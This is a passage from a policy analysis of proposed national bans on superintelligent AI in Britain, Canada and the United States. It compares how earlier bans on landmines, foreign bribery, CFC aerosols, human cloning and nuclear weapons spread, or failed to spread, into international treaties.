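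The British drafters also borrowed from domestic law, for example by using the same formula for fines as the Online Safety Act. Using domestic language makes sense for both bills because judges and parliamentary lawyers already know how to read it, and a sponsor can tell doubtful colleagues that they have accepted it before.

The two bills do share some less common concepts: both restrict "precursors" to superintelligence, single out AI that does AI research, set long prison terms and direct the government to seek agreements with other countries. Campaigners and researchers had discussed most of these ideas for years, so the sponsors could have found them independently. The word "precursor" is the best evidence of a common author, but still weak evidence, because it is only one word. It is unusual for an AI skill, though arms control and drug laws already use it for ingredients.

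### Advocacy groups as carriers

Campaigners have put their own words into bills before. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare nearly a million American bills with model legislation written by companies and interest groups. They found at least 10,000 bills from an eight-year period that were copied almost entirely from such models, and more than 2,100 of them became law. Those groups had an easier task than ControlAI, because the fifty state legislatures share a language and a similar legal system, while a Canadian or Japanese sponsor would have to rewrite much of the British draft.

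American legislators have also used campaigners' words on superintelligence, though so far mostly to explain why they are acting. Section 2 of S. 4214, Sanders's bill on data centres, sets out the reasons for a moratorium. In a draft of the bill (U.S. Senate, 2026), that section quotes the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* and its 2023 letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful models. A court could use such passages to interpret the law, but they impose no duties.

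ControlAI's wording has spread between countries in a similar way. Its Canadian campaign statement describes superintelligent AI as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. ControlAI gave nearly the same description of the systems covered by Sobel's earlier British amendment on emergency shutdowns. This is the clearest case of shared text on superintelligence between two countries, but ControlAI wrote both versions, and the Canadian one is not a bill.

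The statement asks Canada to negotiate an international regime that would prohibit superintelligence, on the principle of "trust but verify". It says Canadians need protection from superintelligence "at home and abroad" but does not call for a Canadian ban. More than 30 MPs and senators supported the campaign when it started, days before the government published its national AI strategy, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*.

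The supporters include the former Liberal ministers Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, four Conservative MPs, and Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs. ControlAI also gathered parliamentary signatures in Britain before it had a sponsor for a bill, so the Canadian campaign may be at an earlier stage. But legislators can sign a statement without deciding how to define the crime or which companies to prosecute, so some of the Canadian signatories might not vote for a text like Sobel's.

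The Canadian government has moved slightly in the same direction but has not accepted a prohibition. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a global "technology stability" body, CityNews reported. Around the same time, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, warned against letting a few Silicon Valley companies set the rules and "pull up the ladder behind them". He also dismissed numerical estimates of extinction risk as guesses. A Canadian bill would therefore meet opposition from the country's best-known developer, although Cohere's objection to rules written by its larger rivals applies less to a ban that would also bind those rivals.

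Outside Britain and the United States, no national parliament appears to be considering a bill to ban superintelligence. The support in Canada shows that ControlAI can win over legislators in a second country, but it does not yet show that Britain's bill influenced them.

### AI bans that have already spread

Governments have copied or repeated some prohibitions on AI. Kazakhstan's bans on manipulation and social scoring resemble the EU's, Brazil's bill contains similar ones, and many countries have introduced measures against deepfakes. These bans cover particular uses of AI. A company can obey them and keep developing more capable models, so governments could adopt them without giving up an industry or a military advantage.

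A Canadian bill shows how quickly a ban can spread when people are worried. In June 2026 the government proposed a regulator for AI chatbots after learning that OpenAI had not told police about troubling messages from the suspect in a school shooting. The same bill would follow Australia in banning children under 16 from social media, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. Australia's regulator had already found that many children under 16 still had accounts. Canada proposed the ban anyway, perhaps because its ministers believed they could enforce it better or because acting mattered more to them than the early results.

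Canadian officials expected the bill to take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up. Leading AI developers may release several generations of models in that time.

AI laws are also too new to show whether copied laws work as well as the originals. South Korea has not started imposing fines, and the EU has postponed many of the duties in its own law. None of these laws has forced a developer to abandon a frontier model. For a ban on superintelligence to spread, some governments would have to prohibit work they regard as a race, and no AI law has yet tested whether they would.

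## How did earlier national bans spread, or fail to?

Treaties followed early national bans on landmines, foreign bribery and ozone-destroying aerosols roughly three to twenty years later. Bans on human cloning spread quickly in Europe but never became a worldwide treaty, and few of America's other allies copied New Zealand's ban on nuclear weapons. In most of these cases, the first country had already stopped doing much of what it banned, so it gave up little by going first. An American ban on superintelligence would be more like the American law against foreign bribery, which put American exporters at a disadvantage until other governments passed similar laws.

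| Ban | Early national law | International text | Gap | Binding since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | Belgium, 9 March 1995 | Ottawa Convention, 3 December 1997 | 2 years 9 months | 1 March 1999 |
| Bribery of foreign officials | United States, 19 December 1977 | OECD convention, 17 December 1997 | 20 years | 15 February 1999 |
| CFCs in most aerosols | United States, 17 March 1978 | Montreal Protocol, 16 September 1987 | 9 years 6 months | 1 January 1989 |
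| Human cloning | Germany, 13 December 1990 | European protocol, 12 January 1998 | 7 years 1 month | 1 March 2001 |
| Human reproductive cloning | Britain, 4 December 2001 | UN declaration, 8 March 2005 | 3 years 3 months | Never binding |
| Nuclear weapons | New Zealand, 8 June 1987 | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 7 July 2017 | 30 years 1 month | 22 January 2021 |

### Landmines

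Anti-personnel mines can explode underfoot decades after a war ends. The US Congress acted against them first, suspending American exports for a year in October 1992. Belgium passed the world's first comprehensive national ban in March 1995, according to The Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*. It had stopped making the mines in 1990, so no factory had to close. A second Act in 1996 gave the authorities three years to destroy their stocks, except for a limited number for research and training, according to *Letter dated 17 October 1996 from the Permanent Representative of Belgium* (1996).

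Other countries soon followed. Austria destroyed its stocks of mines in the summer of 1995 and had its own ban in force by early 1997, according to Human Rights Watch. Canada, France and Switzerland announced moratoriums. Formal negotiations at conferences in Vienna and Geneva failed because the countries could not agree on what to do about the mines, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, instead invited governments to sign a total ban in Ottawa by the end of 1997, whether or not the major military powers came. In December 1997, 122 countries signed, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

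The ban on anti-personnel mines seems to have spread mainly by emulation. Governments won praise as humanitarian leaders for giving up a weapon that most of them seldom used. But the treaty would probably have come without Belgium's law. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention* largely credits the Red Cross and an international campaign, which worked with a core group of countries that included Belgium. The campaign started in 1992, before Belgium passed its law, and Austria might have passed the first ban if the Belgian parliament had hesitated.

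Belgium did much the same with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. It banned them in 2006, and in 2007 it became the first country to ban investment in their producers, according to The Monitor. A treaty followed in 2008. Other governments may follow Belgium's example, or campaigners may find it the easiest place to start.

The mine ban also influenced the United States, which never joined. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would adopt almost all of the ban. Bower, in *Entrapping Gulliver*, credits campaigners and American politicians who pointed out the gap between what officials said about the harm to civilians and what the armed forces were allowed to do. The ban's influence was fragile. President Trump loosened the policy in 2020, and President Biden restored it but then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. The next year Estonia, Finland, Latvia,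 Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. They had joined when they felt safer, and a country might likewise abandon a superintelligence ban if it came to feel threatened.

### Foreign bribery

In the mid-1970s more than 400 American companies admitted making questionable payments, many of them to foreign officials. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which made it a crime to bribe foreign officials for business. No other major exporter had a comparable law. Some governments let companies deduct such bribes from their taxes, according to U.S. *Senate Report 105-277*.

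American companies complained that the ban on bribing foreign officials was losing them contracts, and the government responded by seldom enforcing it. Brewster, in *Enforcing the FCPA*, argues that this was a deliberate strategy. Presidents and Congress sought an agreement that would bind other countries to similar rules, and officials stepped up enforcement only after they had one. The ban had therefore been law for twenty years before the United States fully accepted the loss of business that enforcing it could bring.

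In August 1988, Congress directed the executive branch to encourage trading partners to pass laws against foreign bribery similar to the US law. More than nine years later, the United States and 32 other countries signed a convention at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, according to President Clinton in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1998). The convention requires each member to make foreign bribery a crime. A US government guide, *OECD Antibribery Convention*, lists 41 members, including France and Germany.

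The Senate report says the efforts that began with the 1988 instruction "eventually culminated" in the convention. But the report argued for a bill to carry out the convention, which was a reason to emphasise Congress's part. Corruption scandals in Europe and the campaign group Transparency International, founded in 1993, had also made it harder for European governments to defend bribes as a normal business expense.

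Even so, the FCPA is the clearest example among these bans of a national law leading to a treaty. Competition usually discourages strict laws, but here it helped to spread one, because American exporters had a strong reason to want their competitors under the same rule. The Senate report cites allegations of foreign bribery in about 180 international contracts since mid-1994, worth nearly $80 billion. Without the FCPA, American companies could have paid bribes too, and Washington would have had much less reason to spend years negotiating.

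An American superintelligence ban might have the same effect on Google or OpenAI, which would not want a foreign company to build what they could not. But weak enforcement in the meantime would be much more dangerous than it was with bribery, because a single unpunished project could produce a superintelligence. A treaty also does not guarantee steady enforcement at home. In February 2025, Trump paused new FCPA investigations, and prosecutors resumed them in June under narrower guidelines.

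### CFC aerosols

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018) puts Sweden's ban first, in January 1978, two months before the American one. But the American ban took effect sooner. Companies had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols in October 1978, while Sweden would start its phase-out only in June 1979, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978). (EPA is the Environmental Protection Agency.)

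American shoppers had already brought about much of the fall in CFC use before the ban on CFCs in aerosols began. Emissions from aerosols fell by 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. Many brands had switched to other gases or to pumps, and regulators exempted uses that were hard to replace, such as some medical inhalers. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes the ban as fast and cheap. The ban cut American production of CFCs for aerosols by nearly 95%.

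A few countries, including Canada and Norway, followed the American ban on CFCs in aerosols, but Europe's main producers did not. Britain exported CFCs, and its government listened closely to the manufacturer Imperial Chemical Industries. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont and other American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. This was probably mainly because American customers had stopped buying CFCs for aerosols, rather than because production had moved abroad. CFCs were expensive to transport, so companies made them near their customers. By the mid-1980s, growing use in refrigerators, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in aerosols.

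The United States was the first country to ban aerosols, but in 1982, when new studies predicted less damage to the ozone layer, members of its delegation said they would not have banned them if they had known this in 1977. A year later the United States changed course and asked other countries to copy its ban. Sunstein points out that such an agreement would have put new costs on other countries and almost none on American companies. Negotiators were still deadlocked in 1984.

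New evidence and better business prospects broke the deadlock. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, decided to support international limits. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs, but only if governments restricted the cheaper product. In 1987 President Reagan's economic advisers found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, and the Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action.

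The 1978 ban helped by giving American companies less to lose from a treaty and more reason to look for substitutes. But the discovery of the ozone hole would probably have led to some treaty anyway. Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained by making the Montreal Protocol's cuts even if no other country had, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. A government that thinks the danger from superintelligence is small and expects a rival to win the race would not expect to gain from a ban of its own.

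The protocol also put pressure on countries that stayed out. Under the original *Article 4*, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They also had to agree on a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and members that did not object to the list then had to ban imports of those products from non-members. Members could still import from a non-member if it had supplied data showing that it obeyed the protocol's limits and a meeting of the members agreed that it did.

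That exception is a comparable-law condition, but it is better than the one in Sanders's data centre bill because it depends only on the treaty's own ozone and trade rules. The threat probably helped persuade exporters of cars and refrigerators to join, including South Korea in 1992. Richer members also agreed in 1990 to help poorer ones pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

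### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Eleven months later, 19 European countries signed a protocol against cloning human beings. Germany had banned human cloning in 1990, but the signatories were mostly reacting to Dolly. Their near-simultaneous promises illustrate Galton's problem, the difficulty of telling whether countries copied one another or responded separately to the same event.

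Britain thought it had already banned human cloning through the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which regulated work on embryos. But the Act defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, and cloning works by putting a cell's nucleus into an egg. On 15 November 2001 the High Court agreed with the ProLife Alliance, a campaign group, that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. Within 19 days, Parliament passed an emergency law making it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation".

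Six weeks later, on 18 January 2002, the Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the ruling, a minister told MPs (Hansard, *Cloned Embryos*). The 1990 Act had therefore covered cloning all along, and there had been no emergency. Parliament had lost little by acting, because hardly anybody wanted to clone a baby.

The two British laws are a warning for anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence. The older law's definition caused problems because it described the technique that scientists knew in 1990. The emergency law avoided this by banning a physical act that doctors could easily recognise. A ban on training a superintelligence would be harder to write that way, because training has no equally clear moment at which the crime begins.

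An attempt at a worldwide treaty against cloning babies failed, even though nearly every government opposed the practice. France and Germany proposed the treaty in 2001, but the United States and its supporters also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain allowed. In 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration against all human cloning that was "incompatible with human dignity". It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, and Britain voted against it. Congress failed to pass a ban because of the same disagreement over research. The House of Representatives twice passed bills that banned research cloning as well, but the Senate passed neither, and the United States still has no federal law against reproductive cloning.

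National bans on cloning would have spread even without Britain's emergency law, because few people wanted to clone a child, there was no race to do it, and most governments lost nothing by giving up the technology. The UN's failure to agree on a cloning treaty is more relevant to superintelligence. Countries that all want to ban superintelligence might still fail to agree on a treaty, because some also want to ban precursors, such as automated AI research, while others want to keep them for medicine.

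### New Zealand's nuclear-free zone

In 1985 David Lange's government refused entry to an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, because the US Navy would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons. According to ADST, which collects American diplomats' recollections, the US suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand on 17 September 1986. Parliament passed the nuclear-free law in June 1987, after New Zealand had already faced most of the consequences.

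Congress then downgraded New Zealand from "ally" to "friend", which NZHistory's *New Zealand becomes nuclear free* calls a largely symbolic act. Lange said the loss of the alliance was a "price we are prepared to pay". President Reagan avoided economic retaliation, according to the Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985*. By 1989, 52% of New Zealanders would rather have broken defence ties than admit nuclear-armed ships. The main opposition party dropped its objections the following year, and the law has survived every change of government since. No American warship visited until 2016.

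New Zealand's law shows how a small country can enforce a rule against a powerful one that will not disclose what its warships carry. The prime minister may approve a warship's visit only if satisfied that it will have no nuclear weapons on board. Doubt is enough to refuse a ship, so nobody has to inspect it. A country that barred the products of companies building superintelligence abroad could likewise require each developer to show that it was not building it.

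Few American allies tried to copy New Zealand's nuclear ban. Denmark came closest in April 1988, when its parliament voted to remind every visiting warship that Danish ports did not admit nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain objected, Prime Minister Poul Schlüter called an election over the vote, and his next government adopted softer wording. The Pacific islands of Palau had adopted a nuclear-free constitution earlier, in 1981, but the United States would not complete an agreement on self-government and aid while the constitution conflicted with it. After years of failed referendums, Palau made the nuclear clause easier to override and accepted the agreement.

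A global treaty banning nuclear weapons did not come until thirty years after New Zealand's nuclear-free law. New Zealand has joined it, but no country with nuclear weapons has. *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act*, a sympathetic account of the law, credits it with "paving the way for a global ban", but the treaty owes more to the campaign against landmines. The treaty's supporters copied that campaign's method of negotiating without the major powers.

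If Britain banned superintelligence against American wishes, it would take a larger risk than New Zealand did, because it depends on the United States for intelligence, military technology and most of its advanced AI chips. But New Zealand's experience suggests that people can come to value a law more after an ally has punished their country for it.

### Which case most resembles superintelligence?

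| | Mines | Foreign bribery | CFCs | Cloned babies | Nuclear weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Low | High | High | Very low | Low | Possibly enormous |
| Military value | Moderate | None | Low | None | Very high | Possibly very high |
| Detection | Fairly easy after use | Hard | Easy in the atmosphere | Hard | Hard on a ship, easier at a factory | Hard, except for large projects |
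| Substitutes | Other weapons | Honest bids | Other chemicals, at a higher price | Fertility treatment, adoption | Few | Specialised AI, for some uses |
| Capable actors | Dozens of states | Any exporter | A few large companies | Skilled laboratories | Fewer than ten states | A few companies, for now |

Bribery is the closest case in commercial value, because a country that was alone in banning it could lose business to its rivals. CFCs mattered to more people. In 1975 a DuPont spokesman said that industries connected with them contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. But companies could replace CFCs with something else to sell, while a company that gave up bribes could only hope that its competitors would do the same. An AI company that gave up superintelligence would be in a similar position to the company that gave up bribes, with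 far more money at stake if developers are right about what superintelligence could earn.

Nuclear weapons are the closest match to superintelligent AI in military value, because governments that have them believe their survival may depend on keeping them. This is a bad sign for a superintelligence treaty. More than 120 countries signed the mine ban within three years of Belgium's law, but the countries that valued mines most stayed out. New Zealand gave up an ally's protection rather than weapons of its own. A ban by the United States or China would require a leading power to give up something it thought might decide a war, and no country did that in any of the five cases.

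Detecting banned AI research is most like detecting bribery, which both sides try to hide. The evidence is in company records and employees' memories. The FCPA therefore also requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to keep accurate accounts, and prosecutors can bring a case over false accounts without proving who received the money. The British draft's registers of computing customers could serve the same purpose. CFC production can be detected from air samples, but AI research has no equivalent test. In 2018 scientists discovered this way that somebody was making a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

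Superintelligence now has no adequate substitute, much as CFCs had none in about 1980. DuPont's scientists had found several replacements by then, but Maxwell and Briscoe report that all were too toxic or too expensive, and the company stopped funding the research because customers would not pay more while CFCs were legal. Specialised systems that design drugs or predict the weather might provide part of what people want from superintelligence. A ban could make these systems more profitable, and their developers might then support it, as DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol. But specialised systems would not relieve a government's fear that a rival was building superintelligence.

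The CFC industry is also the closest match to frontier AI in how few companies could make the product. In 1978 EPA listed five American producers, and DuPont alone had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. The United States has about as many frontier AI developers. Officials can negotiate with so few companies and watch them closely. But CFC plants stayed large and expensive, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so the number of organisations able to build a dangerous system should grow.

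No single case matches superintelligence on every feature, because none combines great commercial value with great military value. DuPont could lobby for a CFC treaty without generals objecting that it would give rivals a military advantage. Nuclear weapons never had a consumer market. Superintelligence might have both kinds of value, in which case its opponents would face resistance from companies and defence ministries at once.

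Cheating would also do more damage to a ban on superintelligence than to the bans on CFCs or landmines. If 5% of CFC production had continued in secret, the ozone layer would still have recovered, but more slowly. A mine treaty that most armies obey still saves many lives. If 5% of superintelligence projects continued and one succeeded, the ban could fail completely. Inspections would therefore matter more than in any of the five cases, and a treaty without the United States or China would be worth much less than the Ottawa Convention was without them.

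### Famous bans are the ones that spread

These cases are a poor guide to how often bans spread, because people are more likely to remember the bans that did. Suppose countries pass 100 bans, each the first of its kind, and ten spread. If historians cover nine of the ten that spread and nine of the 90 that didn't, half the bans they cover will have spread, although only a tenth of all the bans did.

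Singapore banned the sale of chewing gum in 1992, and hardly any other country did the same. Bhutan banned the sale of tobacco in 2004 and lifted the ban in 2021. Other bans spread but didn't last. Iceland, Finland, Norway and the United States all prohibited most alcoholic drinks in the early twentieth century. Judged only on its first few years, prohibition would have counted as a success, but all four countries had largely given it up by 1935.

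Governments are also more likely to pass a ban when they have little to lose from it, and such bans are easier for other countries to copy. Belgium no longer made mines, and Americans were already buying fewer CFC aerosols. If those bans spread because countries had little to lose, they are weak evidence of how a ban would spread when countries have a lot to lose. The FCPA is better evidence for that case, and it took twenty years to spread.

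Finland banned matches made with white phosphorus in 1872 because the fumes rotted factory workers' jaws. Denmark followed two years later. Switzerland banned them in 1879 but repealed its ban in 1882, after people kept making the matches illegally and complained that the alternatives were bad. In 1898 French chemists introduced a safer compound that worked nearly as well. Seven countries signed a treaty against white phosphorus matches in Bern in 1906, 34 years after the first ban but only eight years after the safer compound appeared. A comparable substitute for superintelligence would be AI that people could reliably control and that delivered most of the same benefits.
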